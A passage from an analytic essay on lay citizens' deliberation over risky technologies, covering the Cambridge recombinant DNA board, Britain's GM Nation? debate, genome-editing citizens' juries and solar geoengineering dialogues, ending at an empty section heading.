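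Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that both Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's work. Praise from both sides is a decent sign that the members understood the evidence. Hayes's answer about EK2 is a better sign, because he could explain the rule's purpose and drawbacks.

The board declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its task. Its report also counted it as an advantage that members had never worried about the universities losing funds or researchers if the city banned the work. This made the board more independent than a panel of biologists, but a restriction can cause such losses, and a body that ignores them could be too quick to restrict. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, later told the Crimson that the debate had dealt almost entirely with accidental release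 and had ignored deliberate misuse. The board therefore never addressed whether the findings themselves are dangerous, which is the question behind later disputes over publishing pathogen research.

### The ordinance and its aftermath

On 7 February 1977 the council voted on an ordinance based on the board's report. Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, which the council rejected. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that he then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance, but filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition. The 9–0 vote therefore overstates the council's agreement. The council still enacted almost all of the board's recommendations, even though the board could only advise.

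The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city and added the EK2 rule. Laboratories had to write safety manuals, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether those organisms had survived in workers' bodies. Each institution's safety committee had to include an outside community representative. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more containment than P3 plus EK2. A new city committee would review all proposals. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure of the facility.

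The scientists obeyed the ordinance, but some resented it. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained to the university's provost that it forbade work the NIH would have allowed. "We need to be cloning now", he wrote. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who feared delays at home, did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. Cohen worried that researchers would avoid restrictions by moving their work like this, and local rules are particularly easy to avoid. Councillor Barbara Ackermann, who steered the board's proposals through the council, thought a ban would be futile because scientists would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

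The dispute subsided for a few years, then returned with commercial biotechnology. By 1979 the city's committee had lost so many members that it could barely function, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. When the company Biogen proposed a Cambridge laboratory in 1980, a former member of the review board told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". The reconvened board found that some sewers near the site were wooden pipes more than 100 years old that leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste before it reached the sewers. The council passed revised rules in 1981 by 8 to 1, with Vellucci voting against.

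A year later Biogen applied to expand, and no citizens came to object. Meanwhile Somerville and Boston, which had no rules, were having the argument Cambridge had already had. About 200 Somerville residents attended a meeting on a laboratory planned by another company, the Genetics Institute. The company gave up on the site when the city withheld a permit, opened in Boston after another dispute, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. One reason Biogen preferred Cambridge, according to its internal papers, was that "the battle […] has been fought".

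This comparison suggests that settled rules helped end the conflict, but it can't show how much the nine lay people contributed. By 1982 Cambridge also had several years of experience with the research, and it badly needed jobs and tax revenue. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city. The rules have lasted. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires strict conformity with the NIH guidelines. According to Scheffler, ninety communities in Greater Boston had regulations on recombinant DNA by 2024.

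### Britain asks everyone

Britain's debate began with much less trust. The "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s had damaged confidence in official assurances about food, and campaigners were destroying GM crops in government farm trials, which tested the effects on wildlife of growing herbicide-tolerant crops. In 2001 an advisory commission recommended a public debate on whether to commercialize the crops. The government agreed, and according to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues it pledged to take the public's views into account alongside expert advice. It also ordered separate reviews of the science and the economics.

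The debate, called "GM Nation?", ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official but unpaid evaluators, describes how it worked. Months earlier, people in nine small workshops had explored which questions about the issue mattered to them. Eight of the workshops were for people with no particular involvement in the issue, and the ninth was for people who were already active. The organizers used these questions to frame the debate. They then held six large public meetings, which about 1,000 people attended. Local authorities and voluntary groups ran more than 600 other meetings, bringing the estimated total to 20,000 participants. Anyone could fill in a questionnaire at a meeting or online, and the organizers received 36,553 responses.

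The public meetings and questionnaires were an open consultation. To check them, the organizers recruited 77 people to reflect a broad cross-section of the population and divided them into ten groups. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* notes that the organizers excluded anyone with much prior knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members read the official material, did their own research and kept diaries. They filled in the public questionnaire at the start and again when they returned.

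For a third source of evidence, the evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to survey the country immediately after the debate, using the attitude questions from the public questionnaire. The survey figures below come from Ipsos' *GM Food*. The open questionnaire figures come from *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a summary of the official report by the campaign site GMWatch.

| Source | Who took part | What they thought |
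|---|---|---|
| Open questionnaire | 36,553 responses from anyone who chose to send one | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 8% were happy to eat GM food |
| Recruited groups | 77 people, chosen as a cross-section | They opposed early commercial growing but preferred delay to a permanent ban |
| National survey | 1,363 people, in a quota sample | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and 39% did neither |

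A random sample of 36,553 responses would have had a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but these responses did not come from a random sample, and their large number made the result look more precise than it was. The questionnaire and survey figures come from different questions, so the gap between 54% and 36% does not measure the bias exactly. But Rowe and colleagues concluded that participants were more negative about GM food than the public. McCarthy reported that the industry went further, claiming that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, and that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this claim. Self-selection could have produced the bias without any orchestration.

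The recruited citizens were also wary but less certain, and they saw more potential benefits, such as cheaper medicines. Just over half of the open respondents wanted the equivalent of a ban on a capability, while the recruited groups wanted something closer to a moratorium. A minister who relied on the questionnaires would have concluded that further research could hardly change the public's mind, but the recruited groups' views suggested that it might.

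### Whether learning hardened opinion

The official report concluded that the more people engaged with GM issues, the harder their attitudes became, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). Among people who volunteered, this could simply mean that opponents were keener to engage. The evidence that learning changed anyone's mind comes from the 77 recruits, whom the organizers questioned twice.

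Over the two weeks, the recruits became more convinced of some benefits, especially medical ones, but also more worried about the risks. They ended up almost completely uncertain about the long-term effects on human health. This is some evidence against the view that people oppose a technology only because they don't understand it. But there was no control group, so that summer's news coverage may explain some of the change, and 77 people are too few for precise estimates.

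The organizers nevertheless presented these groups as a control, and used them to argue that the general public did not have completely different values from an activist minority. After Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend challenged this in a letter to *Nature*, the organizers put less weight on the claim and stressed what could be learned from the groups about how opinions develop. This was sensible, because the groups' participants agreed with the activists that Britain should not grow GM crops yet, but disagreed with them about whether it ever should.

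The national survey supports part of the organizers' conclusion. Although only 36% opposed GM food, 85% thought too little was known about its long-term health effects. More than four in ten saw possible benefits for consumers, and about as many saw them for the environment. The public was uneasy and largely undecided, which is fairly close to the recruits' initial views.

### The evaluation and the decision

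Rowe and colleagues found that people enjoyed the large meetings and generally thought the organizers ran them fairly and competently. Their main criticisms were that participants did not represent the public, that there was too little time and money, and that the debate had little influence on policy. The organizers had fought for more time and a doubled budget. Michael Meacher, who had been environment minister until 2003, told The Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". The evaluators received the final list of objectives only after the first workshop, and most were too vague to measure.

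The timetable made it hard for the debate to influence ministers. The science and economic reviews were not published until July, when the debate was ending, and the first results of the farm trials came even later. Participants therefore discussed GM crops without the evidence ministers would mainly rely on.

On 9 March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced the decision to the House of Commons. Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape in the trials, at least under the farming methods tested, and would approve one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions. Beckett based this on the trials and the advice of independent scientists (Hansard, 2004). She also mentioned the public's wish for caution, strong regulation and clear labelling, and argued that the government's rules met it. But Rowe and colleagues found no clear input from the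 debate in the policy. Rejecting the two crops matched what many participants wanted, but this is weak evidence that the debate influenced the decision, because the trials alone gave ministers sufficient reason to reject them.

John Whittingdale, for the opposition, asked what the point of the debate had been if the government ignored it. He said it had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial GM crops, but that figure covered only the people who had sent in questionnaires. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) had reported the much lower survey figure less than three weeks earlier. Beckett replied that the commission had never intended a referendum. This was correct, as the debate's terms of reference asked only for questions, discussion and information for the government. But ministers had promised to listen without explaining what that would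 involve, so participants had some reason to feel cheated.

Friends of the Earth accused the government of showing "two fingers to the British public", in FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004), and prepared to fight the remaining approvals. On 31 March Bayer, the only company authorized to grow GM maize in Britain, abandoned the crop, citing the government's constraints. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* reported that the government now thought it unlikely that anyone would grow GM crops there for the "foreseeable future". Opponents got the delay they wanted through a company's commercial decision, after the government had approved the maize.

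### Why the Cambridge board had more influence

The Cambridge board had an easier job in several ways. The council had stopped the research until it heard from the board, so it needed an answer, and the board's recommendations could go almost directly into an ordinance. "GM Nation?" produced a range of views on a much broader subject, and European law prevented Britain from deciding alone. More people took part in the British debate, but the Cambridge members spent far longer with the evidence and had to agree on rules.

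The Cambridge case is good evidence that lay people can examine a technical risk closely enough to impress scientists on both sides, and that elected politicians will sometimes follow their advice. It provides little evidence about selection by lottery, since the city manager picked the board's members. It is also a weak test of whether researchers would accept a severe restriction from such a body, because the board recommended letting Harvard and MIT go ahead with some extra precautions. If it had recommended a permanent ban, the universities might have sued or moved the work, and the board might have received less praise.

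The board also dealt with a local risk, which suited a city government. Cambridge could inspect the laboratories, and the people most exposed to a leak into the sewers could vote for the council. But Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, pointed out that people came to the university from all over, so if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". A lottery among Cambridge residents would not have given people elsewhere a say either.

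## Citizens' juries on human genome editing

Genome editing means changing DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to its target. When doctors edit a patient's blood cells to treat sickle cell disease, the patient's children don't inherit the change. An edit to an embryo is heritable because the resulting child can pass it on. Many of the people whom heritable editing would affect do not exist yet, so they cannot sit on a panel the way Cambridge residents sat on the board that reviewed their own city's safety.

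### The societal consensus test

In December 2015, the US National Academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington on genome editing. Its organizing committee concluded that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. The second condition gave the public something close to a veto, but the committee did not specify which society had to agree, how broad the agreement had to be or who would decide whether it existed.

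In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, altering the CCR5 gene to try to make the children resistant to HIV. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), the fathers in the experiment had HIV, the mothers did not, and China barred such couples from other fertility treatment. A third edited child followed, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. No society had agreed to this use of editing, and the summit's committee could not enforce its conditions.

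Expert bodies were already moving away from the consensus test, as Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023) describe in *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*. In 2017, the US National Academies recommended allowing heritable editing in "only the most compelling circumstances", after robust public discussion. The organizers of the 2018 summit, which opened in Hong Kong the day after He's announcement, thought heritable editing could become acceptable with independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternatives, long-term follow-up and attention to societal effects. A 2020 report from the US academies and the Royal Society recommended extensive societal dialogue. This is a much weaker requirement than consensus, because a country can hold a dialogue and remain as divided as before.

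### The Australian jury of 2021

Australian law makes heritable editing a crime. In June 2021, 23 Australians spent four days at the Museum of Australian Democracy in Canberra discussing when human genome editing might be acceptable. Researchers from the universities of Tasmania and Canberra organized the jury with a government grant of $460,000, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*

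The organizers recruited more carefully than most. They first interviewed members of the public about their views on genome editing, then chose jurors who reflected both the country's demographics and the range of views they had found. They also surveyed a control group of 21 people who did not deliberate. Seven experts gave evidence. According to the UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's *The Australian Citizens’ Jury on Genome Editing*, one of them, the bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully, asked whether "correcting" genetic defects might reduce tolerance of difference and support for disabled people.

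barnoldlaw's blog post *Genome Editing* (2021) reproduces the jury's twelve recommendations from the organizers' interim report. Most jurors supported more research into heritable editing. They wanted the public to take part in any approval process, and they wanted approved uses limited to helping people have healthy, genetically related children. They would prohibit heritable editing for enhancement. They were more willing to accept editing that patients cannot pass on, provided the patients could give meaningful consent. Many of the recommendations had majority but not unanimous support.

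The organizers reported that the jurors' positions changed substantially, mostly towards greater interest in and acceptance of the technology. They also admitted that the jury had not fully discussed the role of private companies or the ethics of using embryos for research. The jurors wanted more time and more critical witnesses. The complaint about witnesses is serious because a briefing that left out good objections could have caused some of the shift towards acceptance.

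The gap on embryos also weakens one of the jury's more permissive recommendations, that research should proceed even with embryos created for the purpose. The organizers returned to the subject in interviews and in an online forum that ten jurors attended. A majority still supported such research in principle, but many were uncomfortable with it, and some thought creating embryos for research would always be wrong. Nicol and colleagues later described the status of the embryo as one of the jury's greatest points of disagreement, which was not apparent from the recommendation alone.

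### The British jury of 2022

British law forbids clinics from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. From 13 to 16 September 2022, a jury near Cambridge discussed whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should consider changing this law for serious genetic conditions. Wellcome Connecting Science, which promotes public learning about genomics, commissioned and paid for the jury. Involve, a public participation charity, designed and ran the discussions.

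All 21 jurors had personal experience of genetic disease. Seven had a genetic condition, nine were parents of someone with one, and five were other close relatives. Genetic Alliance UK, a network of patient organizations, had advertised for volunteers, and 95 eligible people applied. The organizers drew 24 names at random within quotas for sex, ethnicity and experience of embryo testing. Three of the 24, all Black British people with inherited blood disorders, fell ill and could not attend, so the jury lost some of the minority members the organizers had made a special effort to recruit.

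To keep the discussion on ethics, the organizers told the jurors to assume that editing would always make the intended change and no others. This assumption removed one of the two original reasons for waiting. No such technology existed in 2022. Research on human embryos had shown that CRISPR's changes are not always as precise as intended, and scientists cannot check an embryo for unintended changes without destroying it.

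The jurors did not vote before the witnesses spoke. After two days of evidence, 16 jurors voted yes, 2 voted no and 3 did not know. Some then complained that the question was leading, because the word "any" made it very hard to answer no. For the later votes, the organizers replaced the yes-or-no choice with a scale from 0 to 10.

| Position on the scale | Third day | Fourth day |
|---|---|---|
| 10: the government should be debating a change now | 2 | 7 |
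| 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 8: it should consider a change, but only with strong guarantees | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 6: uncertain, but leaning towards yes | 3 | 2 |
| 3 to 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: perhaps acceptable in the future, but not now | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 1 (0: never) | 0 | 0 |

The organizers announced the final result as 17 to 4, counting everyone at 8 or above as a supporter. Two of the other four were leaning towards yes. The remaining two opposed considering a change now but could imagine circumstances that would make it acceptable, so even they arguably answered yes to the literal question. The number of jurors at 9 or 10 rose from 5 to 13 between the third and fourth days, which is better evidence of how the discussion affected them than the final vote.

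The jurors attached 15 conditions, and 20 of them voted online the following week on the final wording. All 20 supported a framework to decide which genetic conditions qualify, mainly to prevent enhancement and other misuse. All 20 also supported rules on consent and protection against discrimination by insurers. Seventeen wanted equal access, free on the National Health Service (NHS).

The least popular condition, which still won a clear majority with 15 votes, would allow editing only when there are no alternatives. The main alternative is preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which a clinic tests several embryos and implants an unaffected one. This works for many families, so the condition could rule out most uses of editing and was probably the jury's strictest.

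### What the evaluators saw

In *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, Curato, Parry and van Dijk found that the jurors generally thought the process was fair and a good use of their time. But some jurors who were marginalized in society also felt marginalized on the jury. Jurors from ethnic minorities tried to raise unequal access to health care, but their arguments gained little traction at the tables. "Representation doesn’t necessarily mean inclusion," one juror wrote. Facilitators passed on the concern, and two of the project's leaders addressed it in front of everyone the next morning. The jurors eventually agreed that diversity and inclusion should run through all of their recommendations.

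The four days were also emotionally hard. Several jurors cried or held back tears. Jurors' reported anger peaked on the third day, when they discussed what makes a condition "serious". Some had lost relatives to genetic disease. Others had conditions that counted as serious and resented the implication that their lives were worth less. A few jurors fell asleep at their tables. Some facilitators asked for free time on the last day, but the organizers decided the jury needed the time to finish the recommendations.

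The two genetic counsellors available throughout were also project leaders, so a juror upset about the process would have had to seek help from the people in charge of it.

Some jurors hoped that Parliament would adopt their recommendations, but most thought the recommendations would be one small part of a longer debate. One expected them to be "manipulated and twisted to fulfil selfish aims". No regulator or parliamentary body had commissioned the jury, so none was obliged to respond. The organizers disagreed about whether a citizens' jury had been the right method for people with such a personal stake.

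The evaluators were independent of the jury's design, but one of them, Nicole Curato, disclosed that she was also helping to lead a planned global assembly that the jury was meant to inform. The evaluation covers only the jury's four days, not how the organizers framed the question or wrote the final report.

### What affected patients can say for the public

Anna Middleton, who led the project, told the jurors that the question was really one for patients. Families like theirs would probably be the only people in Britain offered embryo editing if it became legal. The ban also affects them most, much as a ban on flu experiments most affects virologists. If a government owes reasons to the people a restriction burdens, it should find out what they lose because of it.

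Patients also know things that a random sample would struggle to learn in four days. One juror recalled that at 16, just after her diagnosis, she would have wanted someone to take her condition away. Approaching 50, she was happy with her life and would not remove the condition, though she added that she might feel differently a week before surgery. The jury also revealed a division between parents whose children had died and adults living with a genetic condition. An official who consulted only one group could easily have mistaken its view for that of all patients.

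However, the British jury's organizers chose members to resemble users of genetics services rather than the population, so it was not a mini-public in the usual sense. Its vote is very weak evidence of what the British public would think. It isn't a reliable estimate of patients' opinions either, since people who answer an advertisement about embryo editing may be unusually keen on it. Two-thirds of the jurors were relatives of patients, and some of the strongest doubts came from people who had conditions themselves, so a jury made up mostly of patients might have voted differently.

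Heritable editing also affects people who had no seat on the jury, including people disabled from birth, other NHS patients who need the same money, and those who believe that an embryo has the moral status of a person. The jurors heard from a Christian and a Muslim speaker, but generally felt that religious people should not impose their beliefs on others. A parliament can't set those beliefs aside so easily. When Australia's parliament voted on mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases, 29 members opposed it, largely because of concerns about embryos.

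The British jury is therefore best treated as unusually careful testimony from an affected group. It could persuade a government that the ban harms people and that patients want strict safeguards. To show that the public would accept a change, the government would need a body that included members of the general public.

### The global assembly

Dryzek and colleagues had already proposed their global assembly in *Science* in 2020. It would bring together at least 100 lay people, ideally including many who had taken part in national events. They wanted it to meet early in the issue's development, perhaps just before negotiations at the United Nations, and wanted a documentary to bring the discussions to a larger audience. They argued that lay people can weigh both sides more openly than activists or companies with positions to defend.

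The proposal also called for funding from independent bodies with no material stake in the technology. The British jury arguably did not meet this requirement, since the legal entity responsible for its funder also runs the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a major genome research centre. Middleton and the jury's lead facilitator had both helped write the proposal.

The assembly has not met. When the proposal appeared, its organizers were still looking for partners and money, according to CRISPR Medicine News' *Genome editing must be democratised say leading scientists and practitioners*. *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* (2021), an entry in the public participation database Participedia, describes a smaller plan, for 24 to 100 people over five days. In November 2022, the project was still a "proposed exploratory project", according to Participedia. The organizers later expected to hold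 the assembly in 2024, but did not.

Lack of money is the most likely reason. Science in Public's 2020 announcement, *Why plumbers and teachers should have a say on designer babies*, described national events in the United States, Britain, Australia and China as fully funded, but organizers had to raise money separately for the global meeting. Flying in and interpreting for people from dozens of countries is expensive, and the rule against funders with a stake in the outcome excludes some of the organizations most willing to pay. Organizers of a global assembly on AI will face the same difficulty.

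Several national events did take place. CSPO (2022), a research consortium based at Arizona State University, reported on forums in Boston, Phoenix, Waco and online. France held consultations in six regions with 184 participants, about two-thirds of them students. The organizers asked different questions and chose participants in different ways, so the results cannot simply be combined into a global opinion.

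Even a successful assembly might not have met the 2015 test. Dianne Nicol, who co-wrote the proposal and led the Australian project, said its goal should be to help people understand the community's concerns and expectations, not to decide whether to prohibit heritable editing worldwide. This is a reasonable aim for 100 people with no legal authority, but achieving it would not establish whether people agree about heritable editing.

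### What the authorities did with the results

There is little evidence that policymakers took up the jury's findings, and most of it comes from the organizers. The University of Canberra says that Australia's gene technology regulator and its national medical research council received the jury's report well, but this does not show that either agency changed a rule. The organizers also passed five policy themes to national and international policymakers, according to the Centre for Law and Genetics' *Genome Editing*.

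In 2022, Australia legalized mitochondrial donation, which the jury had recommended. The government had introduced the bill in March 2021, three months before the jury met, so the legalization is very weak evidence that the jury influenced policy.

In Britain, the organizers promised a briefing for policymakers. According to a student essay, Network23's *What’s the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024), the briefing was still unavailable two years later, and it was unclear whether any policymaker had received the jury's results. The fertility regulator ran its own public consultation in 2023 as part of work on revising the law. The ban on pregnancies with edited embryos remained.

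International bodies also carried on much as before. Six months after the British jury, a third international summit met in London, and its organizers concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable. The programme had a session on public engagement, but members of the public took no direct part in the debate. *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, complained that nobody on the programme represented disability rights.

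In May 2025, the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, an international research network, called for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, as Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* reported. Neither this call nor the London summit's conclusion was based on the verdict of a citizens' jury.

### Looser limits than the scientists wanted

Some scientists and scientific societies have asked for stricter limits. In March 2015, the International Society for Stem Cell Research called for a moratorium on clinical use of heritable editing. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists wrote in *Nature* that countries should forbid all such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. They thought a country could later allow a particular use, but only after international discussion and broad agreement at home. One of the 18 was Paul Berg, whose planned experiment had helped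 to start the recombinant DNA debate. In May 2025, two societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group asked for a ten-year moratorium.

Deliberation seems to have loosened the limits jurors favoured. The Australians became more accepting, and over the last two days the British jurors became much keener on an immediate debate. Both juries would still have kept enhancement illegal. In effect, most jurors preferred a future system of strict licences to a permanent ban.

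This doesn't show that lay people are more reckless than scientists, because the societies were mostly worried about what clinics might do with the existing technology, while the British jurors were imagining a perfectly accurate one. Someone could vote 10 on the jury's scale and support a ten-year moratorium without contradiction, since Parliament can debate a law while clinics wait. The Australian jury's call for more research before any approval is also compatible with a moratorium.

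There are also reasons to doubt that a different jury would move the same way. Both juries answered questions that made it easier to list conditions than to refuse, and people who work in genomics helped organize both juries. In a fairer test, the organizers would ask a random sample whether to keep the ban, tell them how often editing currently goes wrong, and give the case for refusal as much time as the case for change.

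## Public deliberation on solar geoengineering research

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), covers proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The most prominent is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* explains that this would imitate large volcanic eruptions such as that of Mount Pinatubo in 1991, which temporarily lowered global temperatures. Another proposal is marine cloud brightening, in which ships would spray sea salt into low clouds so that they reflect more light. Unlike embryo editing, which a parliament can keep out of its own country's clinics, solar geoengineering by one country would cool the planet for every country. Most public deliberation so far has been about whether scientists should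 research these methods, and under what rules, rather than whether anyone should use them.

### Why the research is contested

Critics of solar geoengineering research mostly fear what it could lead to. Computer models cannot harm the climate, and the best-known outdoor tests would have released very little material. But aerosols used to cool the planet could change rainfall in countries that never agreed to them, and temperatures would rise quickly if a cooling programme stopped suddenly. No international body decides who may cool the planet or by how much, and the cost may be low enough for one country to act alone. Governments might also use a technical fix as an excuse to cut emissions more slowly, an objection known as moral hazard. *Cooling a Warming Planet?* (Kaplan, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also describes experts' worry that research gives the idea legitimacy and momentum until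 someone uses it without ever having properly decided to. About 500 researchers have signed an open letter calling for an international non-use agreement, which would end public funding for developing the technology and ban outdoor experiments. Supporters of research reply that a government may one day try solar geoengineering in an emergency, and that it would be better to know the side effects beforehand.

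### The 2010 dialogue

In 2010, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds environmental science in Britain, commissioned a public dialogue while considering whether to pay for geoengineering research. Ipsos' *Experiment Earth?* (2010) describes how 85 people in Cardiff, Birmingham and Cornwall spent a day with scientists and returned a week later to discuss ethics. Some of them then attended a final meeting in Southampton. Participants considered nine technologies, five that would remove carbon dioxide from the air and four that would reflect sunlight.

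The participants much preferred removing carbon dioxide to reflecting sunlight. By the end of the second day, 91% supported planting trees, compared with 41% for whitening clouds, 28% for sulphate particles (the usual material for stratospheric aerosols), 17% for white roofs and 13% for mirrors in space. Many objected that reflecting sunlight would leave the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Support for sulphate particles had risen from 21% after the first day, but with about 82 people answering, the rise could easily be due to chance.

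No participant rejected all geoengineering on principle. The participants cautiously supported research if it proceeded in small, reversible steps, came under international regulation where its effects would cross borders, and did not replace emission cuts. They were probably more favourable than the country as a whole. Ipsos found that 87% of them were concerned about climate change, compared with 71% in a national survey, and that people who doubted climate change were less inclined to support geoengineering.

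The dialogue had some early influence. In March 2010, before it had finished, British research councils held a workshop where scientists designed geoengineering projects. Ipsos reports that the organizers shared the emerging findings there, and that both projects the councils later funded therefore included substantial public engagement. One of these projects was SPICE.

### The SPICE balloon

In the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project, researchers from four universities planned to pump water up a kilometre-long hose hung from a tethered balloon, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. The water could not have affected the climate, but the test would have shown how to build equipment that might one day deliver particles.

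While the test was under review, its funders commissioned more workshops with members of the public. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) reports that participants gave conditional support to the balloon test but would not endorse using solar geoengineering without strong international control. Environmental groups protested against the test, and in September 2011 the funders postponed it to allow more engagement. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, cancelled the test.

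Watson's two main reasons were that there was no international agreement on how to govern such research, and that two people involved in the project had applied for a patent on similar balloon technology before SPICE was proposed. Scientific American's *Canceled* reported that he called the patent application "a potentially significant conflict of interest". In a statement reproduced in *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012), he added that deliberation on these issues would take time, and that the test would lose its value if the team waited. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer named on the patent application, told Physics World (*Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*) that the team had "had enough of waiting".

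The lay workshop participants had not asked for any of this, but they presumably gave their support without knowing about the patent application. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* reported that the funders knew of it before they awarded the grant, but some SPICE researchers learned the details only shortly before the cancellation. Nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing, and the applicants said they wanted to protect the idea, not to profit from it. But participants in a later British dialogue made disclosure of funding and motives one of their main demands, so knowing about the application might well have changed some workshop participants' minds.

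### Boston and Phoenix in 2018

In September 2018, the research consortium CSPO, which also ran American forums on genome editing, held one-day forums on solar geoengineering research with 88 people in Phoenix and 83 in Boston. The organizers chose applicants for diversity and admitted few people with an active interest in the subject. Participants received a 20-page briefing, watched videos and split into 26 groups that each wrote a research plan. Unlike the juries on genome editing, they could simply choose "no research" from a set of cards. They could also combine cards.

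| Research plan | Groups |
|---|---|
| Only small-scale work: field trials, with or without computer modelling and laboratory studies | 15 |
| A large, coordinated national programme, with or without small-scale work | 5 |
| Many large, separately run projects, plus small-scale work | 3 |
| Both kinds of large programme | 2 |
| "No research", combined with small-scale work | 1 |

The last group's plan contradicts itself if read literally, and its members were probably expressing reluctance. Some opposition was also missing from the group plans, since 12% of individuals rated "no research" favourably on their own worksheets.

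All 26 groups wanted scientists to study reflective buildings and other "cool infrastructure", and 89% chose thickening sea ice, but only 15% chose stratospheric aerosols. As in the British dialogue of 2010, participants preferred methods that seemed natural and distrusted adding chemicals to the air. To say that citizens supported solar geoengineering research would be true but misleading, because most groups left out the method that causes most of the controversy.

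The groups agreed that research should be transparent but disagreed about who should oversee it. Most Boston groups wanted an independent advisory committee, while the Phoenix groups chose a wide range of overseers. Several groups that favoured small-scale research were content to leave its oversight entirely to experts.

Surveys before and after the forums showed that participants felt far more familiar with the subject by the end of the day. Their answers to 5 of 18 attitude questions also shifted significantly, mostly towards supporting climate research and, to some degree, solar geoengineering research. But there was no control group, and the briefing lacked input from two organizations that campaign against geoengineering. Kaplan and colleagues invited both, Friends of the Earth and ETC Group, to help design the forums, but neither could send anyone to the workshop, and neither commented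 on the design. The expert committee that reviewed the materials included John Dykema of Harvard, where scientists were planning an outdoor experiment.

### The British dialogue of 2025

By 2025 British public bodies were again funding solar geoengineering research. NERC put £10.5 million into four projects that would use only computer models and historical data. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, announced a £56.8 million programme that also allows small, controlled outdoor experiments. In April NERC commissioned another public dialogue, and Hopkins Van Mil, a company that specializes in deliberation, ran it in September and October.

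The 52 participants spent more than 17 hours in three online workshops and one in person. They broadly matched the population, but the organizers recruited them from a database of people who had volunteered for earlier deliberations and had not taken part. They were therefore probably more willing than most people to join a discussion, though there is no obvious reason why they would have been more favorable to solar geoengineering.

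Most participants had never heard of solar geoengineering and at first took it for science fiction or even an "elaborate ruse". Two arrived believing that aircraft were already spraying chemicals to block the sun. Over the five weeks, most came to regard it as serious research, and many came to support the research strongly. Others became more cautious as they learned about the risks. A few never changed their minds, for instance because they thought people should not "play God" with the planet.

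Participants welcomed computer modelling, which they considered cheap and unable to make matters worse. They disagreed about going outdoors. Some thought that models oversimplify and that waiting for better ones would waste time the climate doesn't have. Others doubted that any country could ethically test something that might affect the whole world. Their conditions for outdoor experiments included the following:

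- A governing body, preferably a global one, has approved the experiment.
- The people who live nearby have agreed to it.
- It is small, safe in the long term and away from populated areas.
- Rich countries do not use poorer ones as a testing ground.

For any kind of research, participants wanted scientists to publish unwelcome results, disclose their funders and involve the public, and they insisted that the work must not distract from cutting emissions. They disagreed about whether to exclude for-profit companies. Most were wary of ever using the technology, but only a few ruled it out, and many would keep it as a last resort.

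In all of these deliberations, from 2010 on, participants let limited research go ahead and set conditions for the next step. The first condition on the list, taken strictly, amounts to a moratorium, because no global body exists to approve outdoor experiments. It is hard to tell how many of the 52 would have taken it strictly, because Hopkins Van Mil counted no votes and used words such as "many" and "some" instead. The company also acknowledged that the dialogue had not explored outdoor experiments in depth, and recommended a separate deliberation on them.

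### Whether the specialists produced the shift

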